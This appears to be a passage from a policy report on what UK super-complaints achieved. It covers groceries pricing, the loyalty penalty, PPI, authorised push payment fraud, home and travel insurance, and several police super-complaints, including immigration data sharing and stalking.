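In July the CMA found that supermarkets generally understood the rules and were trying to follow them. It found some confusing or misleading promotions, which it would investigate further, but no significant harm from price matching. Norton Rose Fulbright called this "a relatively clean bill of health". But shoppers spent about 40 per cent of their grocery money on promoted items, so even a small share of misleading offers could affect a lot of spending. The CMA asked the government and the Chartered Trading Standards Institute, a professional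 body, to improve the guidance for retailers, and published its own advice for shoppers on unit prices.

After the groceries pricing super-complaint, the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) followed up individual promotions and closed the case once it had published the outcome (*Groceries pricing super-complaint*, 2015). As a result of the complaint, Asda committed in 2016 to change some of its offers, and the Chartered Trading Standards Institute published new, clearer guidance later that year. The complaint did not lead to a new legal duty for supermarkets.

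The OFT had already published principles on food pricing before Which? complained, so regulators knew about misleading promotions. The complaint made the CMA return to the subject and report on it within three months. It is hard to say whether shoppers paid less as a result, because nobody separated the complaint's effect from that of the fierce price competition between supermarkets at the time. The advice on unit prices didn't solve the problem. When the CMA examined unit pricing again in 2023, during high food inflation, it found that retailers still displayed unit prices inconsistently and called for changes to the law.

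### The loyalty penalty: one complaint and five markets

Citizens Advice based its 2018 complaint on its £4 billion estimate, which covered mobile phones, broadband, cash savings, home insurance and mortgages. The CMA agreed there was a serious problem. It found yearly price rises, high exit fees, complicated cancellation procedures and unfair automatic renewals, according to *How Super-Complaints Have Shaped UK Legislation and Regulation* (Rankin, 2024). The CMA made recommendations to the government, the FCA and Ofcom, which had more direct powers over the five markets.

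The strongest result was in insurance. Since January 2022 the FCA has required home and motor insurers to offer renewing customers a price no higher than they would offer an equivalent new customer. Insurers can still raise prices, but they can no longer win customers with a cheap first year and recover the money from those who stay. The FCA forecast that this would save consumers £4.2 billion over ten years, though some of the gain to loyal customers would come from people who used to switch every year and would lose their discount.

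The FCA had started examining home insurance pricing before Citizens Advice complained. It published its early findings and opened a full market study in October 2018, a month after the complaint and well before the CMA responded. The rule that insurers now follow came out of that study, and the FCA would probably have acted on insurance without the complaint. But Citizens Advice and the CMA made it harder for the FCA to settle for a weak remedy, such as another warning on renewal letters, and may have helped extend the argument beyond insurance.

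Results in the other markets were weaker. Ofcom required phone and broadband companies to tell customers when their contracts were ending and what deals were available, a measure it had proposed before the complaint. Most large mobile companies also agreed to reduce bills for some customers who had finished paying for their handsets. The FCA considered making banks pay a single interest rate to long-standing savers with easy-access accounts, but did not go ahead.

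The CMA also used its existing powers against automatic renewals in markets that Citizens Advice had not named. After it investigated antivirus software, McAfee and Norton agreed in 2021 to make refunds easier to get. These cases are fairly good evidence of the complaint's influence, because the CMA opened them as part of its follow-up work.

The government took longer to act. Parliament passed the *Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024* almost six years after the complaint. Its subscription rules require companies to give clear information before a customer signs up, send reminders before a free trial or contract renews, and make it easy to leave. The government first expected these rules to start in spring 2026, then postponed them until autumn 2026 at the earliest.

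Citizens Advice's complaint helped put automatic renewals on the government's agenda, but ministers had other reasons to act by then. Subscriptions to streaming, food boxes and software had become much more common, and the government was already rewriting consumer law. The rules are also narrower than the complaint. They should make it easier to leave a contract, but they do not stop companies from charging loyal customers more.

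Rankin also credits the complaint with a claim for about £3.3 billion in compensation from the mobile networks Three, O2, Vodafone and EE. Justin Gutmann, who wants to represent the affected customers, filed the claim in November 2023, and it covers an estimated 28.2 million contracts. The link is weaker than Rankin suggests, because Gutmann did not need a super-complaint to sue and he filed five years later under competition law. The CMA's findings may still have helped him bring the claim.

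### Whether complaints divert regulators

A regulator that spends its time answering complaints may have little left for problems it considers more important. The National Audit Office's *Enforcing competition in markets* (2005), a review by Parliament's spending watchdog, found this problem at the OFT. The OFT had chosen five priority areas, including credit, housing and healthcare, but its competition cases did not fully reflect those priorities because most came from complaints. The House of Commons Committee of Public Accounts agreed in 2006 that the OFT relied too heavily on complaints and told it to start more investigations on its own initiative.

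This criticism was about competition complaints of all kinds. The OFT had opened 5,900 complaint cases since 2000, but only a handful of super-complaints. Super-complaints could not have caused most of the problem, even if every one had been a distraction.

A single super-complaint can still be expensive if it leads to a major inquiry. The National Audit Office's *Progress Report on Maintaining Competition in Markets* (2009) put the average market study at just over 12 months and £380,000, about a twentieth of what the OFT spent on market studies in 2007–08. When the OFT reviewed its own studies in 2007, it found that about three fifths had either had at least some of their recommendations carried out or been well received and seemed to have influenced the government. It judged about a fifth unsuccessful, and it was too early to tell for the rest. Neither the OFT nor the National Audit Office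 separately assessed studies that began with a super-complaint.

There is also a case for letting outsiders influence a regulator's priorities. By 2009 some competition lawyers and economists believed that the Office of Fair Trading (OFT) was less interested in small markets because it was concentrating on cases with the greatest impact. A super-complaint can bring such a market to the regulator's attention. In its 2011–12 annual report, the OFT credited complaints about sub-prime credit, card surcharges and travel money with helping it to win "important improvements for consumers".

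The duty to respond limits a regulator's freedom to drop a weak case quietly. Of 32 competition cases the OFT closed after the 2005 review, it ended 17 simply because they were no longer priorities. It could also refuse to pursue a super-complaint on those grounds, but it would have to publish its reasons and might have to defend them. Defending its reasons on the pub complaint involved a tribunal case, a public consultation and another year of work before the OFT confirmed its original answer.

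## What financial super-complaints changed

Consumer groups have used three procedures to complain about finance. They used the general procedure for consumer markets to complain to the OFT about home credit and payment protection insurance, and Citizens Advice used it again in 2018 to complain about the loyalty penalty. Which? used the payments statute in 2016 to complain about bank transfer fraud, and the financial services statute in 2025 to complain about home and travel insurance.

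The OFT could study a financial market and refer it to the Competition Commission for a market investigation. The PSR and the FCA also write rules for the firms they regulate, so they can fix a problem more directly than the OFT could. But a complaint about one of their markets may also be a complaint about how well they have regulated it.

### Home credit: a quick referral and a modest remedy

In June 2004 the National Consumer Council complained about home credit, small cash loans whose repayments an agent collects at the borrower's door, usually every week. About two million people borrowed this way, many on low incomes, and one lender, Provident, had more than half the market. The council argued that borrowers paid very high prices because lenders hardly competed for them.

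The OFT referred the market to the Competition Commission that December. In November 2006 the commission agreed that weak competition was costing borrowers tens of millions of pounds a year. One reason was that only a borrower's existing lender knew whether they paid reliably. In 2007 the commission ordered lenders to share payment records with credit reference agencies, publish their prices on a comparison website, and give larger rebates to people who repaid early. It decided against a price cap.

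The council deserves much of the credit for these rules because its complaint led directly to the investigation. But the rules relied on borrowers comparing lenders, and many doorstep borrowers have few lenders to compare. Provident closed its doorstep business in 2021 after a surge of complaints that it had lent to people who could not afford to repay. The 2007 order did little to address that problem.

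### Payment protection insurance: two processes, one of which paid

Payment protection insurance (PPI) covers a borrower's repayments if they fall ill or lose their job. In September 2005 Citizens Advice told the OFT that PPI was expensive, that its exclusions made claiming difficult, and that lenders sold it to people who could never claim, such as some self-employed workers.

The OFT responded in December by announcing a market study, which it began in April 2006. In October it reported that borrowers rarely shopped around for PPI, because the lender offered it while they were concentrating on the loan. In February 2007 it referred the market to the Competition Commission.

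After two years, the commission concluded in January 2009 that lenders faced almost no competition when they sold PPI to their own borrowers, and it estimated that they had overcharged borrowers by about £1.4 billion in 2006. If the overcharge stayed at that level, borrowers paid roughly £4.7 billion too much between the complaint and the commission's report. The commission decided to ban lenders from selling PPI alongside a loan or in the seven days afterwards, to give borrowers time to compare policies. It also decided to ban single-premium policies, where the lender added the whole price to the loan at the start and charged interest on it.

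Barclays appealed, and in October 2009 the Competition Appeal Tribunal ruled that the commission had not properly considered how inconvenient it would be for borrowers to buy the loan and the insurance separately. The commission did the missing analysis, reached the same decision a year later and issued its order in March 2011. The main bans took effect in April 2012, by which time most large lenders had already stopped selling PPI.

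The order did not refund existing customers. Compensation came through a separate process run by the Financial Services Authority (FSA), the FCA's predecessor. The FSA had begun regulating PPI sales in January 2005, eight months before the super-complaint. It published a critical review of those sales in November 2005 and began fining firms the next year. Customers whose lender rejected their complaint could go to the Financial Ombudsman Service, which settles disputes between people and financial firms. In 2008, as PPI cases accumulated, the ombudsman asked the FSA to deal with the problem across the market.

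In August 2010 the FSA published rules and guidance on how firms should judge PPI complaints. It also expected firms to consider customers who had not complained but might have suffered from the same failings. The British Bankers' Association challenged this in the High Court, arguing that the FSA could not use its general principles to make firms compensate customers for sales that had complied with its detailed rules. The court rejected this argument in April 2011, and the banks dropped the case the following month. In 2014 the Supreme Court opened another route to compensation by ruling for Susan Plevin, whose lender had not told her that about 72 per cent of her PPI premium was commission.

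Firms paid customers about £38 billion in PPI compensation between January 2011 and the end of 2019. Norton Rose Fulbright's account gives Citizens Advice too much credit by tracing these payouts back to the super-complaint. The complaint led directly to the market study, the market investigation and the sales bans, but the compensation depended on the FSA's powers, the ombudsman and two court cases, none of which needed a super-complaint. The compensation also addressed a different problem from the commission's concern that borrowers paid too much for PPI. Most of it went to people whose lender should not have sold them the policy, or should have sold it differently.

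Citizens Advice probably still made some difference to total payouts. By 2010 the OFT and the commission had both found that the whole market worked badly, so lenders could hardly blame the problem on a few careless salespeople. The FSA would probably have secured large payouts without those findings, though perhaps later.

### Payment fraud: from a refusal to compulsory refunds

In an authorised push payment fraud, a criminal tricks someone into sending money from their own account, for instance by posing as their bank or builder. Banks normally had to refund payments that a customer had not authorised, but victims of this fraud had authorised the payment, so their bank usually owed them nothing. In its September 2016 complaint, Which? argued that banks had too little reason to prevent the fraud while their customers bore the losses. It wanted banks to take on more of the liability.

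The PSR replied in December that banks could do more to catch suspicious payments, but it refused to make them liable. It did not think the evidence justified this, partly because the industry had no reliable figures for the fraud. It also worried that guaranteed refunds might make customers less careful. Instead, it had the industry work on collecting data and responding faster to victims' reports.

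The data was the most useful part of that first response. UK Finance, the banks' trade body, counted about 44,000 cases in 2017, with losses of £236 million, of which victims got back 26 per cent. In November 2017, the PSR proposed that banks should refund victims who had taken reasonable care. Banks and consumer groups then negotiated a voluntary code, which began in May 2019. The PSR also ordered the six largest banking groups to check that the name a customer typed matched the name on the account receiving the money.

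By 2022 victims were getting back 59 per cent of their losses on average. Refunds varied widely between banks because each bank decided for itself whether a customer had been careful enough. One bank refunded about a tenth of its customers' losses that year and another about nine tenths. Some payment firms never joined the code. Which? publicised refusals and kept asking for a compulsory scheme.

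Payments law prevented the PSR from turning the code into a rule until Parliament changed the law in 2023 and required the PSR to act. Since 7 October 2024, banks and other payment firms have had to refund most victims who sent money within the UK, normally within five working days and up to £85,000 per claim. The sender's bank and the receiving bank each pay half, which gives both a reason to stop the fraud. A bank can deduct up to £100, and it can refuse to refund a customer who was grossly negligent, unless the customer was vulnerable.

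Between October 2024 and June 2025, firms refunded about 88 per cent of the money lost in cases the rules covered, according to the PSR. This isn't directly comparable with the 59 per cent for 2022, which included losses the new rules leave out, such as payments abroad. Even so, the improvement is large, especially for customers of the banks that used to refund least.

Which? has a strong claim to credit for this result. The fraud grew quickly after 2016, so ministers would have faced pressure to act anyway. But it also grew in many other countries, and few of them made banks refund their customers. In Britain, the data, the code and the compulsory scheme each built on the one before, in a series that began with the PSR's response to the Which? super-complaint.

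### Home and travel insurance: a complaint about the firms and the regulator

Which? made its next super-complaint nine years later, in September 2025, just after the FCA had published its own review of the subject. *Home and travel claims handling arrangements* (2025) covered 15 home insurers and eight travel insurers. As Which? pointed out, the FCA found "ongoing customer harm" but did not say whether any firm had broken the rules.

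Which? said three features of the market were damaging consumers: poor claims handling, inappropriate sales processes, and a failure to apply and enforce the FCA's rules and other law. The third was largely an accusation that the FCA itself had shown a "pattern of consistent failure" to protect consumers.

The evidence came from 24 interviews, an online survey of 3,322 people who had made claims, and a barrister's review of policies from five home and four travel insurers. Which? had also used a large language model to analyse 8,500 ombudsman decisions, as it explained in *Regulation of the Consumer Insurance Market* (2026). It found many cases of needless delay and distress, but could not tell from the decisions how often insurers had paid too little, or by how much.

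The FCA's own figures showed that these markets were unusual. In 2024 insurers accepted 99 per cent of motor claims, 80 per cent of single-trip travel claims, 71 per cent of combined home claims and 63 per cent of buildings-only claims. According to the FCA's *Response to Which?’s super‑complaint on addressing poor consumer outcomes* (2025), part of the gap arises because customers misunderstand what their policies cover. The data also count reports of uninsured losses as declined claims.

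Which? made three requests. The table shows how the FCA answered them and what had happened by November 2026.

| Request | Answer in December 2025 | Position by November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Urgent action against firms that break the rules, with formal enforcement where necessary | Rejected the charge that it had done too little; reported two enforcement investigations since July | Three investigations involving home and travel insurance |
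| A market study | Refused; promised a narrower analysis of how sales processes affect customers | Analysis of sales channels under way in May |
| A joint review of insurance law with the government | Refused; the government also thought the law sufficient | Which? still wanted a review |

The FCA gave practical reasons for refusing a market study. It lacked data on one fairly narrow question, whether people who bought through a comparison website or a broker fared differently from those who bought directly. It thought a targeted analysis would answer this sooner than a market study would. On claims handling, it preferred to continue work it had already planned. It did not rule out going further if the analysis revealed wider problems.

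It did widen a planned review of outsourced claims handling to include how insurers pay the companies that handle claims for them, and it focused a planned review of service quality on home and travel insurance. A new working group of trade bodies and consumer groups would look for ways to help customers understand their cover.

The FCA also publicised a figure of 79 per cent for satisfaction with claims handling, which Insurance Post's *FCA partly rebuffs Which? but widens insurance crackdown* repeated. The figure is weaker evidence than it looks because it covers people who made "an insurance claim" (Jones, 2025, *FCA expands insurance work in response to super complaint*), and so includes drivers, whose insurers accept nearly every claim. The formal response contains more relevant figures from the FCA's consumer survey. Of people claiming on combined home policies, 40 per cent had a problem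 with their latest claim, compared with 35 per cent for multi-trip travel policies and 36 per cent for motor insurance. On this measure, home and travel insurers were not much worse than the rest of the industry, and the case against them rests more on how often they turn claims down.

Reactions were cautious. Sobers reports in *FCA responds to Which? insurance super-complaint* that Rocio Concha, policy director of Which?, called the announced work a "first step towards fundamental reform". James Daley of Fairer Finance, a consumer group that rates insurers, told Insurance Post that the response was unlikely to be enough. He blamed a race to sell the cheapest policy, which led insurers to cut cover, and wanted comparison sites to show which firms treated claimants fairly.

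### What the FCA had delivered by late 2026

In May 2026 the working group was running and the FCA was examining whether some sales channels led to more rejected claims, according to its interim director of insurance in Insurance Post's *FCA outlines how insurers must up their claims game* (2026). Soon afterwards Which?, by then a member of the group, told a House of Lords committee that all the promised work was on schedule. But it doubted that voluntary measures or awareness campaigns would be enough, because insurers were under so much pressure to compete on price.

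In November the FCA and the ombudsman published a joint report explaining existing rules on claims handling. They told insurers to keep claims moving, update customers and take responsibility for the companies they hire, according to Actuarial Post's *Insurance firms called on to improve claims handling*. The FCA also announced that it had opened six investigations into insurers under its Consumer Duty, which requires firms to deliver good outcomes for customers. Three involved home and travel insurance. If those three include the two that the FCA had reported in December, it had added only one in eleven months.

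The FCA's list of key actions that month contained no new rule for home or travel insurers. Several of the biggest figures in the list came from other markets, such as more than £200 million in compensation for motorists whose insurers had undervalued their cars. The FCA had already reported that compensation in December 2025, so it was not a result of the super-complaint.

After 14 months, it is too early to call the complaint a failure. The PPI and fraud complaints had not produced a binding change by then either, and the FCA still had until the end of 2026 to publish its promised progress report. The FCA's response listed signs of success, including fewer complaints and higher acceptance rates, but set no targets for them, so it will be hard to tell from these measures alone whether the FCA has done enough.

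### Asking a regulator to judge itself

When a super-complaint criticises the regulator, the law puts the regulator in the awkward position of judging its own conduct. The FCA could perhaps have objected that its own enforcement was not a "feature" of the insurance market, but it gave the accusation a full chapter and rejected it.

Which? and the FCA were partly relying on different evidence. Which? used public information, which showed that the FCA had opened no enforcement investigations in general insurance and protection in the year to March 2024, and had agreed only one formal undertaking on unfair insurance terms in six years. The FCA replied that it did most of its work without formal enforcement and that confidentiality law prevented it from publishing much of the detail. For example, it had written to 32 insurance firms about unfair terms since January 2022, which led to changes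 in 40 terms and more than £11 million in compensation.

Outsiders cannot check whether these private interventions were adequate, but they can see more than before because the FCA had to give reasons for its answer and released figures to support them. This disclosure may be the most dependable benefit of criticising a regulator in a super-complaint, because it doesn't require the regulator to admit fault, which regulators seldom do.

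The FCA was tougher on the barrister's review. It objected that the sample was small and that Which? had not shown how insurers applied the disputed terms in practice. That is a lot to ask of an outsider, since the insurers hold the claims files and the FCA can demand to see them. The FCA did agree that some of the wording might be unclear or out of date, and promised to raise this with the firms.

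The House of Lords Financial Services Regulation Committee provided a more independent check through its 2026 inquiry into home and travel insurance. At the first public session in June, witnesses questioned whether enforcement had kept pace with the evidence of poor outcomes (Garlick, 2026, *Lords inquiry hears concerns over FCA enforcement*). An FCA director later told the committee that the Consumer Duty had "teeth" (Kenning, 2026, *FCA defends Consumer Duty to House of Lords Committee*), but in October the committee still urged the FCA to go "further and faster" (Simms, 2026, *Lords Committee demands FCA goes further and faster on home, travel insurance*).

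The committee cannot order the FCA to act, but its criticism is harder to dismiss as campaigning. Which? took advantage of that criticism in November, when Concha (2026) argued in *Which? asks if the FCA will finally deliver insurance reform* that the regulator had to move beyond dialogue.

The FCA had published its own findings on insurers two months before Which? complained. A complaint only about insurers might have had a friendlier reception, but the FCA could easily have replied that it was already dealing with the problem. Which? had to explain why that work was not enough, which was hard to do without criticising the FCA.

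### What the successful complaints had in common

The complaints about home credit, PPI and payment fraud all ended in binding rules, as did the insurance part of the loyalty penalty complaint. In each case, a public body eventually had power over every firm in the market. That power matters because a firm that improves voluntarily may lose business to one that does not. Under the voluntary code on payment fraud, some customers got almost nothing back, and refunds became more consistent only when every firm had to pay.

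Someone had also put a figure on the loss, though it was not always the complainant. Which? could not measure payment fraud properly in 2016, and the PSR rejected its main request partly for that reason. Once the industry had to count the victims, the banks could no longer argue that nobody knew how serious the problem was.

Persistence mattered most in the fraud case, where Which? kept campaigning for eight years after a disappointing first answer. It less clearly decided the PPI case, where Citizens Advice kept pressing for reform but the ombudsman and thousands of individual claimants did at least as much to maintain pressure. CAMRA also persisted, going as far as a tribunal, but the OFT did not change its position on beer. Four successes are too few to show that any of these conditions guarantees a result.

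The 2025 complaint meets two of the three. The FCA regulates the whole insurance market, and Which? has kept up its campaign. But the complaint lacks a good measure of the loss, because a rejected claim is unfair to the customer only if the insurer should have paid it. Which? has asked the FCA to count enquiries separately from claims, and to publish results by brand and by type of claim, such as storm damage or burglary. Insurers turned down 29 per cent of combined home insurance claims in 2024, and without those figures nobody can say how many they should have accepted.

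## What police super-complaints changed

When Which? complained about insurance, the FCA had to judge its own conduct. Super-complaints about the police mostly avoid this problem, because three national bodies, none of which runs a police force, consider them together. They investigate before they answer, so they can find out much more than a regulator can in 90 days. But they mostly make recommendations, which police forces and ministers can reject.

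### How three bodies reach one decision

A police super-complaint goes to the head of HMICFRS, which inspects police forces. HMICFRS considers it with the College of Policing, which sets standards and training, and the Independent Office for Police Conduct (IOPC), which oversees the police complaints system and investigates the most serious cases.

If the complaint is eligible, the three bodies investigate it. According to UK Government guidance, their team meets the complainant to discuss the evidence, and may then ask forces for information or commission research. The team can look at wider problems than the complaint raised, or focus on part of the complaint. A panel of senior officials considers the issues on behalf of all three bodies, which publish a joint report.

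The report may lead to an HMICFRS inspection, an IOPC investigation or new training material from the College. But each body can use only the powers it already has, and none can rewrite a force's policies or change the law. To get most changes made, they have to persuade chief constables, who run the forces, or the Home Office, the government department responsible for policing.

### The complaints since 2018

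Designated bodies have made at least eight super-complaints since the procedure opened in November 2018.

| Complainant | Year | Subject | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liberty and Southall Black Sisters | 2018 | Sharing victims' data with immigration officials | Finding of significant harm; police did not carry out the main interim recommendation |
| Centre for Women's Justice | 2019 | Failure to use powers that protect women and girls | Recommendations on using the powers |
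| Hestia | 2019 | Response to victims of modern slavery | Recommendations on helping victims |
| Centre for Women's Justice | 2020 | Domestic abuse by police officers and staff | Finding of "systemic deficiencies"; recommendations on handling allegations |
| Tees Valley Inclusion Project | 2020 | Response to ethnic minority victims of sexual abuse | Recommendations on helping victims |
| Criminal Justice Alliance | 2021 | Stop and search without suspicion, and weak scrutiny of searches | Recommendations on using and scrutinising search powers |
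| Suzy Lamplugh Trust | 2022 | Response to stalking | 29 recommendations; every force published an action plan |
| Centre for Women's Justice | 2025 | Very long investigations into sexual offences | Accepted for investigation |

Six of the eight super-complaints are largely about domestic abuse, sexual offences or stalking, partly because many women's organisations are on the designated list. Complainants often gather evidence from groups that are not on the list. In 2019, the Centre for Women's Justice, a legal charity, used accounts from eleven frontline organisations to argue that police were neglecting four legal powers (*CWJ launch super-complaint*).

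### Sharing victims' data with immigration officials

The first complaint came from Liberty, a civil liberties group, and Southall Black Sisters, which supports Black and minority women who have suffered abuse. They objected to police passing victims' and witnesses' details to Immigration Enforcement, the part of the Home Office that can detain people and remove them from the country. They argued that people with insecure immigration status were afraid to report crimes, so offenders went unpunished. They wanted a "firewall" to stop the police sharing this information with the Home Office.

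*Safe to share?* (2020), by HMICFRS, the College of Policing and the IOPC, explains how the investigators tested this. They asked all 43 territorial forces in England and Wales for their policies and did limited fieldwork in six, including London's Metropolitan Police. They interviewed senior officers, data protection officers and the people who led local meetings about high-risk domestic abuse cases, and held focus groups with frontline officers. They also traced how information moved between the police and the Home Office, and asked specialist support agencies for recent cases. They did not seek more evidence from victims because the complaint and other published material already contained victims' accounts.

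The investigators could not establish how often sharing put victims at risk. The available data on people the police referred to Immigration Enforcement did not separate victims and witnesses from offenders. Neither the police nor the Home Office could link a referral to the crime the person had reported. The investigators therefore relied on individual cases to judge the harm, and described the victims' testimony as "clear and troubling".

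They found no evidence that the police intended to put immigration enforcement first, but in some cases officers did put it first. They also found no evidence that sharing a domestic abuse victim's data with the Home Office helped protect the victim. Officers generally knew little about what might happen after a referral, and many of those interviewed began to recognise the problem only during the interview.

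The three bodies concluded that the fear of reporting crimes was causing significant harm to the public interest. They recommended that chief constables immediately stop sharing information about domestic abuse victims when officers only had doubts about the victims' immigration status and no evidence of an immigration offence. The Home Office was to review the law and policy, including the case for a firewall, and publish its conclusions within six months. The three bodies did not endorse a complete firewall, because it might help offenders escape justice and the law requires some sharing to help victims of modern slavery.

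The Home Office's *Review of data sharing* (2021) acknowledges that police continued to share data under revised guidelines from the National Police Chiefs' Council (NPCC), which co-ordinates forces. The review appeared a year after the investigators' report. By then Parliament had also required the Home Office, through the *Domestic Abuse Act 2021*, to review its use of domestic abuse victims' data and to have regard to the investigators' recommendations.

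The Home Office rejected both a complete firewall and one that would delay sharing for a set period. It argued that abusers often lie to victims about their immigration status, and that officials can correct this and tell victims how to apply to stay. Between April 2020 and March 2021 police referred 211 migrant victims of domestic abuse. By October 2021 the Home Office had granted 56 of their applications to stay and had not detained or removed any of the victims. In a letter to the inspectorate, the safeguarding minister, Rachel Maclean (2021), added that limits on sharing might make it harder to investigate crimes.

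These figures only partly address the complaint because they cover people who had gone to the police, while Liberty and Southall Black Sisters were also worried about those who stayed away. The Home Office accepted that even the threat of enforcement could make victims reluctant to report abuse. Twelve of the 211 turned out to be British citizens, which suggests that officers sometimes made referrals on weak evidence.

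Instead of a firewall, the Home Office promised a protocol for migrant victims, under which it would take no immigration enforcement action against a victim while the criminal case continued and the victim was getting help applying to stay.

Two years later, the Domestic Abuse Commissioner's *Police report victims of domestic abuse to Immigration Enforcement* (2023) showed that all 43 forces had shared victims' data at some point between April 2020 and March 2023, making 537 referrals. The period began before the investigators reported, so the figures do not prove that every force ignored the recommendation. But if the Home Office counted referrals in the same way throughout, about 326 of them came after March 2021, more than three months after chief constables received the recommendation.

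None of the 537 referrals led to detention or removal. The commissioner argued that the practice therefore served nobody, while the fear it created still kept victims from seeking help. This is a strong argument against sharing data for enforcement. Sharing may still help some victims sort out their status, as the Home Office claims, but specialist advisers could provide much of that help without a police referral.

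The government made a partial concession in December 2025, when its strategy on violence against women and girls said police would have to obtain a domestic abuse victim's consent before sharing their information with Immigration Enforcement. Sanghi, writing for Southall Black Sisters, attributes this to years of campaigning and to negotiations with the Home Office. The super-complaint gave the campaigners an official finding of harm to use in those negotiations, but it was one part of a much longer campaign.

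Southall Black Sisters' *VAWG Strategy Watch* (2026) calls the consent rule "genuine progress", but objects that it gives victims no protection from enforcement once they agree to share their data. Modern (2026), writing for the Latin American Women's Rights Service, doubts that consent will always be informed. Trafficking victims must already consent before the Home Office receives their data, yet many reach the charity unaware that they have consented.

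Police in Northern Ireland, which the police super-complaint procedure does not cover, went further. Modern reports that in January 2026 they restricted immigration checks on victims and witnesses to cases where officers had reasonable grounds to suspect serious offending abroad. Senior officers must scrutinise these decisions. It is too early to tell whether more victims will come forward, but the policy casts doubt on the Home Office's view that separating the two jobs would be unworkable.

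### Domestic abuse by police officers

In March 2020 the Centre for Women's Justice complained that forces responded badly when someone accused a police officer or member of staff of domestic abuse. The complaint cited 19 survivors. By the time the investigators reported in June 2022, about 165 more women had approached the charity, according to The Bureau of Investigative Journalism (2022).

The investigators examined forces' case files and evidence from victims. The Victims' Commissioner's *Policing watchdogs’ super-complaint on police-perpetrated domestic abuse a “missed opportunity”* gives some of the findings:

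- Files often had no formal declaration of conflicts of interest, so it was unclear whether the people handling a case knew the victim or the suspect.
- Some victims said officers had used their knowledge, status and powers to intimidate them and discourage them from reporting the abuse.
- Forces closed cases after victims withdrew their support, without doing anything more to protect them.
- Forces routinely failed to treat allegations as complaints or misconduct matters, and frequently failed to refer cases to the IOPC.

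Forces had handled so few allegations as complaints or misconduct matters that the investigators could not estimate how many led to misconduct outcomes. A force that seldom starts the process cannot know whether it disciplines abusive officers properly. Without access to the files, an outside charity would have found it very hard to establish how rarely forces did so.

According to the UK Government, the recommendations aimed to make forces follow national guidance and existing legal requirements, and to gather better evidence about what works. Most were for chief constables, the Home Office, the Ministry of Justice, and police and crime commissioners (the elected officials who oversee local forces). The College and the IOPC also set themselves actions.

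Vera Baird, then the Victims' Commissioner for England and Wales, called the report a "missed opportunity". She thought the recommendations were convoluted and involved reviews, audits and inspections when the problems were already clear. She could not see how the investigators had concluded that the police response was "generally good". She wanted a national agreement that a force would immediately send any domestic abuse allegation against one of its officers to another force to investigate.

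Baird's proposal would have dealt more directly with the conflicts of interest, since officers from another force are less likely to know the suspect. Compliance would also have been easy to check, because either another force took the case or it did not. But the proposal would probably have cost more, and local officers would still have had to take urgent steps to protect the victim. The investigators instead recommended that forces do better at something they were already supposed to do, which is much harder to verify.

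The complainant, the Centre for Women's Justice, was also disappointed. In its *Police perpetrated domestic abuse*, director Harriet Wistrich welcomed the exposure of the problem but said that some of the worst accounts of corruption had not been investigated. She continued to call for a statutory public inquiry. Super-complaints are poorly suited to these accounts because they are used to identify patterns across forces. The IOPC can investigate a particular officer separately, but a super-complaint does not oblige it to.

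The organisations that received the recommendations had published their responses by November 2022, five months after the report. The responses describe what each organisation intended to do, so they cannot establish whether later accusations against officers were investigated any better.

### Stalking: deadlines and public action plans

The Suzy Lamplugh Trust, a personal safety charity, made the stalking complaint on behalf of a coalition called the National Stalking Consortium. The investigators reported in September 2024 that police understanding of stalking was improving and that some forces were trying new methods. But officers too often did not take reports seriously enough, and the quality of investigations varied, according to the IOPC's *Changes needed to ensure stalking victims get the right response from police* (2024). HMICFRS published the results of its fieldwork for the investigation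 in a separate annex.

Fifteen of the 29 recommendations were for chief constables. The investigators required each force to publish an action plan within 56 days and report its progress to the NPCC after six months, and every force did both. NPCC (2025) summarised the results, some of which appear below. A stalking protection order is a court order that restricts what a suspected stalker may do.

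| Aim | Progress | Remaining problem |
|---|---|---|
| Train officers | 88,879 completions of online training by January 2025, up 800 per cent since 2023 | Some forces' designated stalking experts had no specialist training |
| Make stalking searchable in crime records | Forces using two of the main computer systems could largely do this already | Many others relied on temporary fixes, such as typing it into a summary |
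| Assess the risk to victims | Most forces screened cases, often at daily meetings | No accredited UK risk assessment covered every type of stalking |
| Consider a protection order in every case | Many forces had staff who prepared applications | Courts sometimes refused an order because the suspect was on police bail |
| Refer victims to support services | Most forces were trying to make more referrals, and faster | Some services asked for fewer referrals because they were full |

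The last two problems were largely outside chief constables' control. Training every officer to refer victims to a charity will not help much if the charity has no staff to see them. The NPCC also reported a recent cut of about 4 per cent in the funding that police and crime commissioners and mayors received for services.

The NPCC's summary relied on forces' own reports. Some forces had not addressed every part of each recommendation, so the summary often referred to "most forces" or "some forces" without giving numbers. Readers have to check a force's action plan to find out about that force. The summary also covered training, meetings and computer systems in much more detail than whether victims were safer. Some forces did admit failings, such as not arresting stalking suspects as often as expected.

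The Suzy Lamplugh Trust welcomed the NPCC's report but remained "deeply concerned" by inconsistencies between forces (Jacques, 2025, *‘Widespread inconsistencies’ remain one year on from stalking super-complaint findings*). The NPCC's own account supports this criticism. Even so, the trust was in a stronger position than Liberty and Southall Black Sisters had been, because it could compare each force's conduct with that force's published plan.

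### Long investigations into sexual offences

The Centre for Women's Justice worked on the most recent complaint, from December 2025, with Cambridge Rape Crisis Centre, Rape Crisis England & Wales and the law firm Bindmans. They began by using freedom of information requests to find out how many sexual offence investigations had taken more than three years.

The number of sexual offence investigations lasting more than three years rose from 533 in 2014–15 to 4,008 in 2024–25, according to the Centre for Women's Justice's *Super-Complaint Launched Over ‘Excessively Lengthy’ Police Investigations into Sexual Offences*. The total for the decade was more than 37,000, and over half of them lasted more than four years. Almost 14,000 investigations that had passed three years were still open at the end of March 2025. The complainants argued that official figures on investigation length hid these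 cases.

The complainants also surveyed 75 survivors, a sample they acknowledged was not representative. More than two thirds were not sure they would report to the police again. This is much weaker evidence than the Home Office data, but it helps explain why delay is harmful even when an investigation eventually finishes.

The complainants also sent requests to every force in England and Wales, and 33 responded. HMICFRS should find it easier to get answers from the rest, because it inspects them. The UK Government announced in January 2026 that the three bodies would investigate. The complainants have asked every force to audit stuck cases immediately, which chief constables could start doing without waiting for the investigators' report.

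### Who checks whether forces follow the advice

The police procedure works well for uncovering facts inside organisations that outsiders cannot easily examine. Investigators could compare policies from across the country, question officers and read files on their colleagues. They had much less control over what happened after they reported.

The UK government's *Independent review of the Independent Office for Police Conduct*, led by Gillian Fairfield, looked at super-complaints in December 2023. By then the three bodies had finished five investigations and were working on two more, but they had not agreed targets for how long investigations should take. Fairfield did not have time to examine super-complaints in detail, but she considered them one of the most significant ways the IOPC worked with other organisations to learn lessons.

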